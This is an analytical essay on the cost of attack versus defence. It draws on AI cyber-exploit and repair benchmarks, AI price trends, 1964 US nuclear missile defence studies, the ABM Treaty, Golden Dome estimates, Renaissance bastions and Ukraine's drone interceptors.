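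Against a defender with $5 million, the attacker starts with a 17 percent chance of success. After a year, the original attack costs $100,000 and has about a 5 percent chance against the same defence budget. But an attacker who still spends $1 million has a 32 percent chance. The defender can therefore afford protection against the attack shown on the chart, but may face a stronger one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models showed that equal growth on both sides can change who has the advantage. The defender's own spending can also change it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models attackers who use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to undermine the defences they face. Bono's arms race ratio divides the rise in the chance of a breach from a little more attack by the fall from a little more defence. With one set of invented values, and an attacker who has not yet invested in AI, the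 ratio is

R = 0.5 + 1.5 × *d*,

where *d* is the defender's investment in AI. The ratio starts at 0.5, so extra defence achieves twice as much as extra attack. It reaches 1 when *d* is one-third and 2 when *d* is 1. Later units of defence achieve less, and a larger defence gives the attacker more to undermine. A ratio measured at the start would therefore be a poor forecast, even if the technology never changed.

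Some analysts plot the surface itself, or several slices of it, as analysts of nuclear missile defence did in 1964. Cosandal and colleagues show the expected number of exploits for many combinations of better attack and better defence. They mark the point where both have doubled, but readers can compare other combinations. The plot still holds some things fixed, including the rate at which new software flaws appear.

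### One score for two tasks

A plot of cost against capability uses a single score for skill at both attack and defence. This works badly for AI models, because models that are equally good at defence can differ widely at attack. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems exploit and repair software flaws. In five software environments whose flaws were not public, systems using Anthropic's Opus 5 had the same average repair score as those using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.217 out of 1, but Opus 5 scored 0.600 on attack and Gemini 0.044.

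Of 209 publicly known flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and its GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161. But GPT-5.5 repaired 178 of the 209, only three more than GPT-5.3-Codex. A chart that used attack skill as its measure of capability would greatly overstate how much defence had improved.

Repair is also only one part of defence. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier generation of AI agents on finding, exploiting and patching flaws. OpenAI's Codex tool, running the model o3, patched 90 percent of the flaws described to it, but succeeded on only 12.5 percent of the tasks that required finding one. If success at finding and patching were independent, it would do both about 11 percent of the time.

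*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) tests finding and patching flaws together. Agents receive a software project but aren't told which flaws it contains or how many, and their patches must block the exploit without breaking the software. Agents that do about equally well on the first attempt differ widely in cost, so even a good measure of defensive skill doesn't show what defence costs.

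The result can also depend on what counts as success. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3 percent of flaws and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 percent of cases. When defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Unit prices and averages

A chart of unit prices, for example of drones and interceptors, leaves out shared costs such as radars. The cost per attack prevented is a better figure, and it also has to include defences that fail. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 test periods in which an AI defender's work had stopped the original exploit. In 92 of them, or 18 percent, another exploit still worked. If repairs cost $1,000 each and failed at that rate, each successful one would cost about $1,210. The rate for finished repairs may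 differ, because some tests covered unfinished work.

A plot of average attack cost can hide the weakest target. If the average cost of attacking ten sites is $1 million, nine of them might cost $1.1 million each and the tenth $100,000. An attacker who needs only one site will choose the tenth and can already attack for $100,000, even if the plotted average isn't projected to fall that low until next year.

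An average can also hide differences between types of flaw. Across the 209 known flaws, a system using Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had a repair rate 22.5 percentage points below its attack rate. For flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, the system exploited all 20 but repaired only 11, a gap of 45 points. An attacker who knew this would look for that type of flaw.

### Floors, ceilings and defenders who have adapted

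If we extend the attack's straight line on the logarithmic chart, the attack in the example costs $1 after six years, but some of an attacker's costs may not fall. If the attack can't get cheaper than $10,000, its line goes flat after two years. Defence that keeps getting five times cheaper each year then becomes cheaper than attack about 4.3 years from the start, although the original lines never cross. If slow work instead stops the cost of defence from falling below some level, as in the earlier calculation, the lines separate faster than the extended lines would.

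Test scores have ceilings. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of the test's 209 known flaws and repaired 178, so a better model could add at most 8 exploits but as many as 31 repairs. As models improve, defence will probably appear to catch up on this test, even if attack improves just as fast on harder software.

Historical data can mislead if it comes from a time when defenders had already adapted. In the earlier example, the attacker spends $1 million every year, and each year attack gets ten times cheaper and defence five times cheaper. A defender who wants to keep the attacker's chance of success at 10 percent has to spend $10 million at first, $22 million after one year, $45 million after two and $90 million after three. If the number of attempts stays the same, a chart of successful attacks would be flat even though the yearly cost of defence has risen ninefold.

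Tabarrok's graph of war deaths shows only the damage that remained after countries had paid for their defences. Schelling cites research by Burton Klein showing that, at the climax of the Second World War, up to a third of German military production went into defence against air attack. A chart of bomb damage alone would leave out that cost.

### More attackers and stronger leaders

Cheaper computing also changes who can use a capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the effects on training AI models with the formula

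performance = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

Here *i* is the money invested in training, *h* converts money into computation, and *a* converts computation into performance. Better chips improve *h* and better algorithms improve *a*. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance each year, so the biggest investors reach new levels first. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect moves the curve left and the performance effect moves it up.

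The attack in the example works the same way. A government agency with $1 million can carry it out now, a gang with $100,000 can do so next year, and a person with $1,000 can do so in three years. By then, the agency's $1 million buys an attack that would have cost $1 billion at the start. The usual attack line shows only the access effect, because it tracks the cost of one fixed attack.

The performance effect can help defenders. If the biggest investors use their newest models to find and repair flaws first, the weaker models that spread later will have less to exploit. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work where performance has reached a ceiling and others catch up, or in biology, where even a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped to design. Investors can also lose their lead if they publish a model's parameters (the numbers that make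 it work) or if someone steals them.

The lead may be short anyway. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several benchmarks. The organisation under attack may also not have access to a leading model. A hospital, for example, benefits only if the technology company with the better model lets the hospital use it or does the repairs itself.

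Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites research finding that the cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, even as existing capabilities have become cheaper. A chart labelled "the cost of AI" could therefore slope up or down, depending on which of these it plots.

### What a 13-fold yearly fall shows

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It summarises a study by the research group Epoch AI, which found the cheapest way to reach a given score at various dates over three years, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30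 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The price of reaching a given score fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It fell fastest for scores that AI had only just reached, by 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, attackers who wait three months pay about a third of the original price, so defenders may have little time before a new capability spreads.

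Other estimates of the fall in price vary widely. An earlier one from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found falls of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. After adjusting for quality, Zhu estimates that AI prices roughly halved in a year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models generate more text per task. The findings probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest option, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market. An attacker who can switch models freely may pay closer to the cheapest price, if the cheap model can do the whole job.

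Zhu's result also depends on which benchmarks measure quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data barely changes the ranking of models, but it changes the estimated yearly price movement by a factor of about 1.6.

Even an exact figure for the price of AI wouldn't show whether attack or defence gains, because both sides buy it. If AI made up the entire cost of attack and defence in the example, both costs would fall 13-fold in a year, and defence would still cost ten times as much as attack. If AI made up 90 percent of the cost of attack and half the cost of defence, defence would cost about 32 times as much as attack after a year. If those shares were swapped, it would cost about 3 times as much.

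The trend suggests that many people will soon be able to afford AI work that only a few can afford now. But the five benchmarks don't test whether a model can break into a network or secure one. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article adds that real work also requires retries, checks and human approval, whose cost probably falls more slowly. Another points out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be due to subsidy.

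### What a sound plot must state

A chart of attack and defence costs can still be useful if it states:

- the attacker's goal, the target, and whether the costs cover one attempt or a year of attempts
- the level of protection, and what the other side spends at each point on a line
- whether the prices are unit, marginal or total costs, counted the same way for both sides
- separate measures of capability for attack and defence, if capability is on the horizontal axis
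- the range across targets, including the weakest one
- whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, which points are extrapolations, and any known floor or ceiling
- what defenders had already done, and spent, when the data was collected
- the value of the target and the budgets of the defender and the likely attackers.

An analyst can draw each side's budget on the chart as a horizontal line. In the fivefold example, the cost of defence drops below the defender's $5 million budget after about five months, and the cost of attack reaches the gang's $100,000 budget after a year. Each side can first afford to act when its cost falls to its budget, and the point where the two cost lines cross doesn't show when that happens.

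## Nuclear missile defence: what a dollar of attack cost to offset

In 1964 the US Department of Defense estimated what it would cost to protect Americans from Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union kept adding more of them. The estimates appear in *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (September 1964), which the government later released with some passages removed.

The department's analysts calculated what share of Americans would survive if the Soviet Union spent *x* dollars on attacking cities and the United States spent *y* dollars on limiting the damage. They also did the calculation with the countries' roles reversed. If survival depends only on the ratio of *y* to *x*, a defender can maintain the same protection by increasing its spending in proportion to the attacker's. If the required ratio rises as spending grows, proportional increases will protect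 a shrinking share of the population.

### Six means of defence

The analysts considered six ways to save lives in the 1970s:

- civil defence, mainly shelters against radioactive fallout
- missiles near cities that shoot down incoming warheads
- missiles near cities that shoot down bombers
- fighter aircraft that intercept bombers further out
- American nuclear missiles that destroy Soviet missiles and bombers on the ground
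- ships, aircraft and submarines that hunt missile-carrying submarines.

To compare such different things, they measured attack in kilopounds, or thousands of pounds of payload that reliably reach their targets. They estimated what each defence would cost to offset one more kilopound, then divided the budget so that the last dollar spent on each defence achieved the same. Fallout shelters were the best value, since $5.2 billion would pay for 240 million places and save 20 to 30 percent of the population.

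### How the ratio changes with scale

The table gives the analysts' estimates for several Soviet forces, in billions of dollars. The mixed forces combine land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

| Soviet forces | Soviet cost | US cost for 70% to survive | Defence per dollar of attack | US cost for 85% to survive | Defence per dollar of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 21 | 16.7 | $0.80 | 32.5 | $1.55 |
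| Mixed, twice as many weapons | 37 | 31.4 | $0.85 | 51.6 | $1.39 |
| Land-based missiles only | 6 | 6.2 | $1.03 | 10.3 | $1.72 |
| Land-based missiles only | 12 | 13.1 | $1.09 | 25.7 | $2.14 |
| Land-based missiles only | 24 | 31.2 | $1.30 | 52.0 | $2.17 |
| Land-based missiles only | 30 | 45.0 | $1.50 | Not given | Not given |

The analysts concluded that the ratio depends on how many people are meant to survive and hardly at all on the size of the threat. This holds for the mixed forces, where doubling the number of Soviet weapons barely changes the ratio but raising the survival rate from 70 to 85 percent nearly doubles it.

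The conclusion fits land-based missiles less well. As Soviet spending on them grows fivefold, the ratio for 70 percent survival rises by almost half. The marginal cost rises faster. Offsetting the Soviet increase from $6 billion to $12 billion costs the United States $1.15 per Soviet dollar, and offsetting the increase from $24 billion to $30 billion costs $2.30.

The Prim-Read strategy for placing interceptors helps to explain why the ratio is so steady elsewhere. The defender gives more interceptors to more valuable cities, so that the attacker can expect the same damage from each missile at any defended city. An earlier Pentagon study, *Damage Limiting* (1964), used this strategy to plan the defence of American cities.

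Suppose a country has three cities, of 3 million, 2 million and 1 million people. One missile destroys a city unless an interceptor stops it, and interceptors never miss. Against six missiles, the defender places five interceptors at the largest city, three at the next and one at the smallest. Destroying the cities then takes six, four and two missiles respectively, or one missile for every 500,000 people, so the attacker can kill at most 3 million people.

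If *N* is the number of missiles, *V* the total population and *D* the number of deaths the defender will accept, the three cities need *N* × *V*/*D* − 3 interceptors.

| Attacking missiles | Interceptors needed to limit deaths to 3 million | Interceptors needed to limit deaths to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 33 |
| 12 | 21 | 69 |
| 24 | 45 | 141 |

Each extra missile requires two more interceptors in one case and six in the other, however large the attack already is. In the September estimates for defences around American cities, the cost of offsetting each extra kilopound also stayed the same over a wide range of attacks. It was about $9.5 million if 70 percent of Americans were to survive, $20 million for 80 percent and $67 million for 90 percent.

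But this steadiness comes partly from the analysts' assumption that each object shot down cost the defence a flat $2 million, on top of its fixed costs. If interceptors sometimes miss, the required ratio can rise with scale, as in the model of a warship under missile attack.

The calculations also assume a well-planned attack. The Soviet Union's best choice was to hit undefended cities first and turn to defended ones only when they were worth more per missile than the remaining undefended targets. According to *Damage Limiting*, a Soviet commander who attacked the most valuable cities first, whatever their defences, would leave up to 14 percent more of the population alive.

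### What the costs left out

If each country spent 1.5 times as much on limiting damage as the other spent on causing it, about 84 percent of Americans would survive but only about 57 percent of Soviet citizens. With the populations projected for 1970, that means about 34 million American deaths and 105 million Soviet ones.

Much of this gap, which seems to show that defence was much cheaper for the United States, comes from the accounting. The analysts left out most of what the United States had spent on its forces up to 1965. For example, they counted its 41 existing Polaris missile submarines at $4.7 billion, or about $115 million each, although another 26 would have cost $5.3 billion, or about $204 million each.

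Leaving out these costs made American attack look cheap, so a Soviet government that spent 1.5 times as much on defence could not buy much protection. When the analysts priced the American forces as new purchases, the calculated share of Soviet citizens who survived rose from 57 to 67 percent.

On the same basis, American survival fell from 84 to 78 percent. But in this case the analysts also removed American anti-submarine forces, which had no Soviet counterpart in the study, so the fall doesn't show how much difference the accounting alone made.

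Leaving out past spending suits a government deciding what to buy next, but it misleads anyone asking whether the technology favours attack or defence.

Both pairs of figures also assume that the country trying to protect its people strikes first and destroys many of the other side's weapons on the ground. If the Soviet Union fired everything at American cities first, about 14 percent less of the population would survive across a wide range of budgets. The same missiles can count as attack or defence, depending on whose survival the analysts are calculating.

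### Several warheads on one missile

The analysts also calculated what it would cost the Soviet Union to offset new American missiles. The United States could add 1,000 pounds of payload on new Polaris submarines for about $7 million. If it divided that payload into five small warheads, the Soviet Union would have to shoot down five objects at $2 million each, or $10 million in all. Each dollar the United States spent on attack would therefore cost the Soviet Union about $1.43 to offset.

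Dividing the payload gave attack the advantage. A one-megaton warhead weighed about 0.73 kilopounds, so a kilopound of these large warheads would have given the defence only about 1.4 objects to shoot down, at a cost of $2.7 million. If that kilopound still cost the attacker $7 million, the defence would have spent only $0.39 to offset each dollar of attack.

The attacker gives up little destructive power in return. The analysts took damage to be proportional to

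*n* × *Y*^(2/3),

where *n* is the number of warheads and *Y* is the explosive yield of each. By this formula, five warheads of 0.1 megatons do about four-fifths as much damage as the 1.4 large ones.

Decoys make defence even more expensive relative to attack. In the study, a Soviet missile aimed at a defended city carries five warheads and 22 decoys that look the same to the defence. Shooting down all 27 objects would cost $54 million, while the missile would cost about $17 million by the analysts' formula.

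These jumps in the ratio are large, but they can't continue indefinitely, because a missile can carry only so much and very small warheads do less damage for their weight. After each jump, the ratio can stay roughly steady as both sides buy more.

### The treaty that limited defence

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack if its surviving forces could kill 20 to 33 percent of the Soviet population in retaliation. If the Soviet Union built a missile defence, the United States could restore that threat by spending about 70 cents for each dollar the Soviet Union spent on the defence.

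Baklitskiy, Cameron and Pifer (2021), in *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*, describe how this reasoning became an argument for arms control. The best answer to a missile defence was to add warheads, and putting several on one missile was cheaper than building more missiles with one each. If both countries built defences and then added warheads to overcome each other's, both would spend a great deal and probably be no safer.

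Soviet leaders did not accept this at first. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, rejected the link between defence and attack at a summit in 1967. Over the next few years, Soviet planners largely concluded that they could not defend the whole country and concentrated on defending Moscow. They had to redesign even the Moscow system because American missiles could send each warhead to a separate target.

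In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The United States activated its site in North Dakota in April 1975 and shut it down the following February.

The treaty kept both countries from paying for large defences, but their attack forces kept growing. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but didn't limit warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. By 1990 the United States had 8,210 warheads on long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 9,416, far more than either needed to overwhelm 100 interceptors. The cost argument explains why defence was a poor purchase, but it was little help in predicting how many weapons each side would build when the other had no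 large defence.

The 1964 analysts had been more hopeful. They thought the United States could limit damage at reasonable cost, and that 70 to 75 percent of Americans would survive if the two sides spent equally. Even then, more than 50 million would have died. Tabarrok's argument that defenders adapt until their losses are tolerable fits this history only loosely. Both governments faced catastrophic losses, yet they left their cities open to attack and relied on the threat of retaliation.

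### Nitze's test and Costlow's objections

In 1985, Nitze turned the arms-race argument into a condition for building a missile defence by requiring that it be cost-effective at the margin. He also required that the defence work and be able to survive a direct attack. A year later, he made clear that the opponent's costs included countermeasures as well as extra missiles.

The 1964 figures show why the rule needs a stated level of protection. When the mixed Soviet force grew from $21 billion to $37 billion, the United States could keep 70 percent of its people alive by spending another 92 cents per added Soviet dollar, which passes the test. Keeping 85 percent alive took $1.19 per added dollar, which fails. If the Soviet Union added only land-based missiles, American defence failed the test at both levels. This last result matters most because an opponent who wants to defeat a defence will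 choose the additions that cost the most to offset.

Supporters of President Reagan's missile defence programme thought new technology would make defence cheaper relative to attack. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) pointed out that a $3,000 personal computer could do roughly the work of a mainframe that had cost $5 million in the mid-1960s. Defences depended heavily on computers to track warheads and tell them apart from decoys, while rockets were already a mature technology. If so, the rapid fall in computer prices should have reduced the cost of defence more than the cost of attack.

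Costlow rejects the rule itself, noting that the United States buys carriers, tanks and fighter aircraft even though an enemy can destroy them with cheaper weapons. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a carrier has many uses even if an enemy could sink it, while a missile defence that an enemy can cheaply overwhelm has lost most of its purpose.

He also argues that the value of what a defence protects should count. If the United States shot down ten North Korean warheads on their way to its cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors cost more than the missiles. That is true, and it is a good reason to buy a defence that will keep working. Nitze's test addresses whether a defence will still work after the opponent responds. If North Korea can add another ten warheads for less than the United States must spend to stop them, the cities may soon be in danger again.

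Costlow's argument from deterrence is better. If a defence could stop 200 missiles, an enemy who wanted to frighten the United States with a small strike would have to fire more than 200, which might look like the start of an all-out war and provoke a response on that scale. The defence would therefore make small strikes less attractive, even if the enemy could overwhelm it for less than it cost.

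The remaining dispute is over how opponents behave. Costlow doubts that they will always be willing or able to spend more, and points out that Russian officials already say their missiles can get through. But the record since the ABM Treaty ended in 2002 suggests that even weak defences provoke a response. Baklitskiy and colleagues report that Russia has developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a manoeuvring glide vehicle to ensure it can get past future American defences. They think similar worries may partly explain China's new missile silos, though China's motives are less clear.

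Nitze's test is therefore most useful for judging defences against Russia and China, which can afford to respond, and less decisive for defences against a poor country with few missiles.

### What homeland missile defence would cost now

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against every kind of missile attack, a project now known as Golden Dome. In May he put its cost at $175 billion. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, found in 2025 that the parts in space alone could cost as much as $542 billion over 20 years.

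CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives the latest estimate, about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a complete system that broadly follows the president's order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035. He says CBO priced a different system from the one he is building, but the government has not published the system's full design, so outsiders can't check which figure is closer.

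Most of CBO's total pays for interceptors in orbit. In theory, these solve the problem of multiple warheads by hitting a missile in its first few minutes of flight, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But satellites in low orbit can't stay above one place. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes CBO's finding that it would take 7,800 interceptors to keep enough within reach of just ten missiles launched together. They would last about five years, so the government would have to buy roughly 30,000 over 20 years, at an average of $22 million each.

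Each missile requires 3,000 interceptors, which cost $66 billion. If the number of interceptors has to grow in proportion to the number of missiles, even an enemy who paid $1 billion for each extra missile and its silo would force the United States to spend $66 per dollar of attack. This ratio applies to missiles launched together from the same region, because other satellites would have moved into range if the launches were hours apart.

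Falling prices would help less than the Heritage Foundation hoped. CBO already assumes cheaper launches than are typical today, and launches still make up less than 5 percent of the cost of the space layer. The main difficulty is that so many satellites are out of range at any moment, which cheaper computers can't change. The 1964 analysts found the same problem with a proposed space system that needed 270 satellites to keep ten in position, and they left that system out of their final calculations.

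Russia or China could overwhelm CBO's system with the missiles they already have. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage is meant only to stop a limited attack by a country such as North Korea or a surprise strike on American leaders. Costlow's objections are strongest in these cases.

Even North Korea may exceed such limits. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, which opposes the project, says North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles with several warheads each. If it launched them all at once, CBO's space layer could engage only half of them. Doubling that layer would cost up to another $743 billion.

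In December 2026 Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Guetlein will not go ahead with interceptors in space if he can't get them at an acceptable price. This condition is easier to meet than Nitze's, because a defence can fit within the budget and still cost far more to expand than it would cost an enemy to overcome.

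## Siege guns and attack drones: how long defence takes to recover

No government has made defence against a large nuclear attack cheap enough to keep pace with the missiles. In some other contests, defenders have lost a favourable cost ratio and later regained it. How long they take to recover matters because attackers can do their damage in the meantime.

### Cannon and bastions

*The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (Hammes, 2021) argues that defence had the advantage in medieval times because castles were costly and difficult to take. Cannon ended that advantage, but only once states had the money and organisation to produce and maintain them.

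In 1494 Charles VIII of France invaded Italy with bronze guns that could travel with his army and quickly break tall medieval walls. He entered Naples less than six months later. Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls backed by earth, which absorbed cannonballs. They added angled bastions, projecting platforms from which gunners could fire along the neighbouring walls and leave attackers no sheltered place to dig or climb. Italian cities built many of these fortifications from the 1520s, and by the middle of the century an army attacking a city that had them usually needed a long siege again.

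Defence took roughly 30 to 50 years to recover, depending on whether the recovery is dated to the first full circuits of bastions or to their spread. Only places that could afford the new walls benefited. Siena began building them in the early 1550s, ran short of money for both the walls and an army, and surrendered in 1555 after a siege of more than a year.

### A $3 million missile for a $35,000 drone

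The Shahed is an Iranian-designed drone that explodes when it hits its target. Russia began importing Shaheds in 2022 and then built its own, which it calls Gerans. The standard model has a propeller and flies at up to about 185 kilometres per hour.

Ukraine at first shot down many of Russia's attack drones with missiles meant for aircraft. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NYT* (2023) reports an estimate by the head of a Ukrainian consultancy that this cost up to seven times as much as launching the drone. The most expensive missiles cost far more. According to Military Times, a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million, about 85 times as much as a Shahed drone, which Russia can make for as little as $35,000.

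Ukraine's cheaper defence against Shaheds is a small drone that chases them and rams them or explodes beside them. These interceptors cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and late in 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said their average success rate was over 60 percent. At 60 percent, Ukraine would need an average of 1.67 interceptors per kill, which would cost about $8,300 at $5,000 each.

The results for February 2026 look much worse. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that interceptors had flown about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, a success rate of about 24 percent. If every sortie used up a $5,000 interceptor, each kill cost about $21,000.

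Both rates could be correct if the 60 percent covers only interceptors that reached a target. The 1,500 kills would then have taken 2,500 attempts, and the other 3,800 sorties never reached a target, perhaps because the crew didn't find the drone. The cost per kill would depend on how many of those 3,800 interceptors landed intact. It would still be $8,300 if all of them did, and about $14,700 if half did.

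February may also have been an unusually bad month. Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv* quotes Syrskyi on difficult weather and a shortage of equipment.

NV's *Record-breaking 15,438 Russian UAVs downed as Ukraine's air defense efficiency surges* (2026) gives the defence ministry's February total, which includes drones destroyed along the front line. That total is ten times Syrskyi's, so it can't come from the same 6,300 sorties. In the two preceding months, front-line units had received over 1,500 interceptors a day. If deliveries continued at that rate and the units used every interceptor, each kill took about 2.7 interceptors, or $13,600. This very rough figure falls between the other two.

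The table compares these costs with the costs of other weapons. NASAMS is a ground-based system that fires smaller missiles than the Patriot, and Coyote and Merops are American interceptors designed to counter drones. The Coyote and Merops prices come from *Cheap interceptors reshape air defence as militaries rethink cost of countering drones* (Gulf News) and *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* (Livingstone, 2026).

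| Weapon | Shots per kill | Cost per kill | Defence per dollar of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 1 (assumed) | $3 million | $86 |
| NASAMS | 1 (assumed) | $1 million | $29 |
| Coyote | 1 (assumed) | $126,500 | $3.61 |
| Merops | 1 (assumed) | $15,000 | $0.43 |
| Ukrainian interceptor, claimed rate | 1.67 | $8,300 | $0.24 |
| Ukrainian interceptor, February sorties | 4.2 | $21,000 | $0.60 |

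Even on the worst reading of the February figures, the interceptors cost less than the Shahed they destroyed. Ukraine would have to use seven $5,000 interceptors per Shahed before the costs were equal.

### Radars, crews and decoys

These prices exclude the equipment and labour needed to bring an interceptor close to its target. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes a network of radars, cameras and microphones that recognise the sound of a Shahed's engine. The commander of drone operations in one leading Ukrainian unit told Military Times that the unit mainly needs better radar. He also said its pilots mostly steer by hand because the AI features sometimes don't work, so each interception still takes a trained person's time.

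Ukraine has not published what this network costs. At $21,000 per kill, destroying a Shahed costs Ukraine $14,000 less than the drone cost Russia. For 1,500 kills a month, the difference is $21 million. If the radars and crews behind those kills cost more than that each month, defence was more expensive than attack. At $8,300 per kill, that threshold rises to $40 million.

Decoys reduce the margin further. Roughly a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are foam and plywood decoys that look like Shaheds to the defence. If crews can't tell them apart, Ukraine has to stop one decoy for every two real drones, which raises the cost of stopping a real one by half, from $21,000 to $31,500. That is about $0.90 per dollar of attack, not counting what Russia pays for the decoys. Some of the 1,500 drones destroyed in February were probably decoys or other cheap models.

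The interceptors would still be worth buying, because a power station is worth far more than either $8,300 or $31,500. But the margin on cost alone is much smaller than a comparison of $5,000 with $35,000 suggests.

### Faster drones

Russia has tried several ways of defeating the interceptors. It fitted some Shaheds with rear-facing infrared lights to blind the interceptors' pilots, and others with missiles to shoot back. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 70% of Russian attack drones in Kyiv downed by interceptor drones* (2026) reports that Russia has also flown drones extremely low. Ukraine still improved. In May 2026 Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones, and Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95 percent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

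Jet engines have worked much better for Russia. The jet-powered Geran-4 reaches about 500 kilometres per hour and the Geran-5 about 600, while Ukraine's Sting interceptor flies at just over 300. The Sting can overtake an ordinary Shahed from behind, but it has to meet a jet head-on, with little time to correct its course. Crews also get less warning. A radar that detects a drone 50 kilometres away gives them 16 minutes against an ordinary Shahed and 5 against a Geran-5.

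Fast attack drones used to be too expensive. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) cites documents leaked in 2024 that list an Iranian jet-powered Shahed at $1.4 million, and Russia apparently wasn't interested. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026) puts the price of the Geran-5 at about $115,000, including $40,000 for a Chinese engine. The Geran-5 is thus more than three times the price of an ordinary Shahed, but about a twelfth of the earlier quote.

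Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) counts about 180 jet drones in all of 2025, roughly 1,500 in July 2026 and more than 2,500 in August. Jets are harder to build, so the total number of drones fell at first, but more drones got through. If the 95 percent interception rate held for all of May, about 375 drones got through that month. In October, Ukraine shot down 4,859 of 6,473 drones and missed about 1,600, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026).

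Russia's cost per drone that gets through is more informative here than the price of a drone. If Ukraine stops 95 percent of Shaheds, which cost $35,000 each, Russia has to launch 20 for one to get through, at a total cost of $700,000. The table applies this calculation to Ukraine's reported interception rates, using a price of $115,000 for every jet-powered drone. The late November figures come from UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*, and the December figures come from The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026).

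| Period in 2026 | Ordinary drones stopped | Russia's cost per ordinary drone that gets through | Jets stopped | Russia's cost per jet that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 95% | $700,000 | Few launched | Not calculated |
| September | Not given | Not calculated | 55% | $256,000 |
| October | 89% | $318,000 | 66% | $338,000 |
| 22 to 28 November | 91% | $389,000 | 77% | $509,000 |
| Early December | At least 95% | At least $700,000 | 80% | $575,000 |

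Switching to jets cut Russia's cost per drone that got through from $700,000 in May to $256,000 in September, although each jet cost far more than an ordinary drone. By December, the cost per drone that got through had risen most of the way back. Small differences in the table mean little because the interception rates come from the Ukrainian military, the November figure for ordinary drones includes decoys, and the Geran-4 may cost less than $115,000. The fall and the later rise are both too large for such errors to explain.

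Ukraine has not regained its cost advantage to the same degree. Its new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones and that missiles for the fighters are running short. If each of these kills takes one missile at $1 million, about the price of a NASAMS round, the average would be $400,000 per drone even if Ukraine spent nothing on the other 60 percent. That is about $3.50 for each dollar spent on the attack. Arming the fighters with cheaper weapons would reduce this figure.

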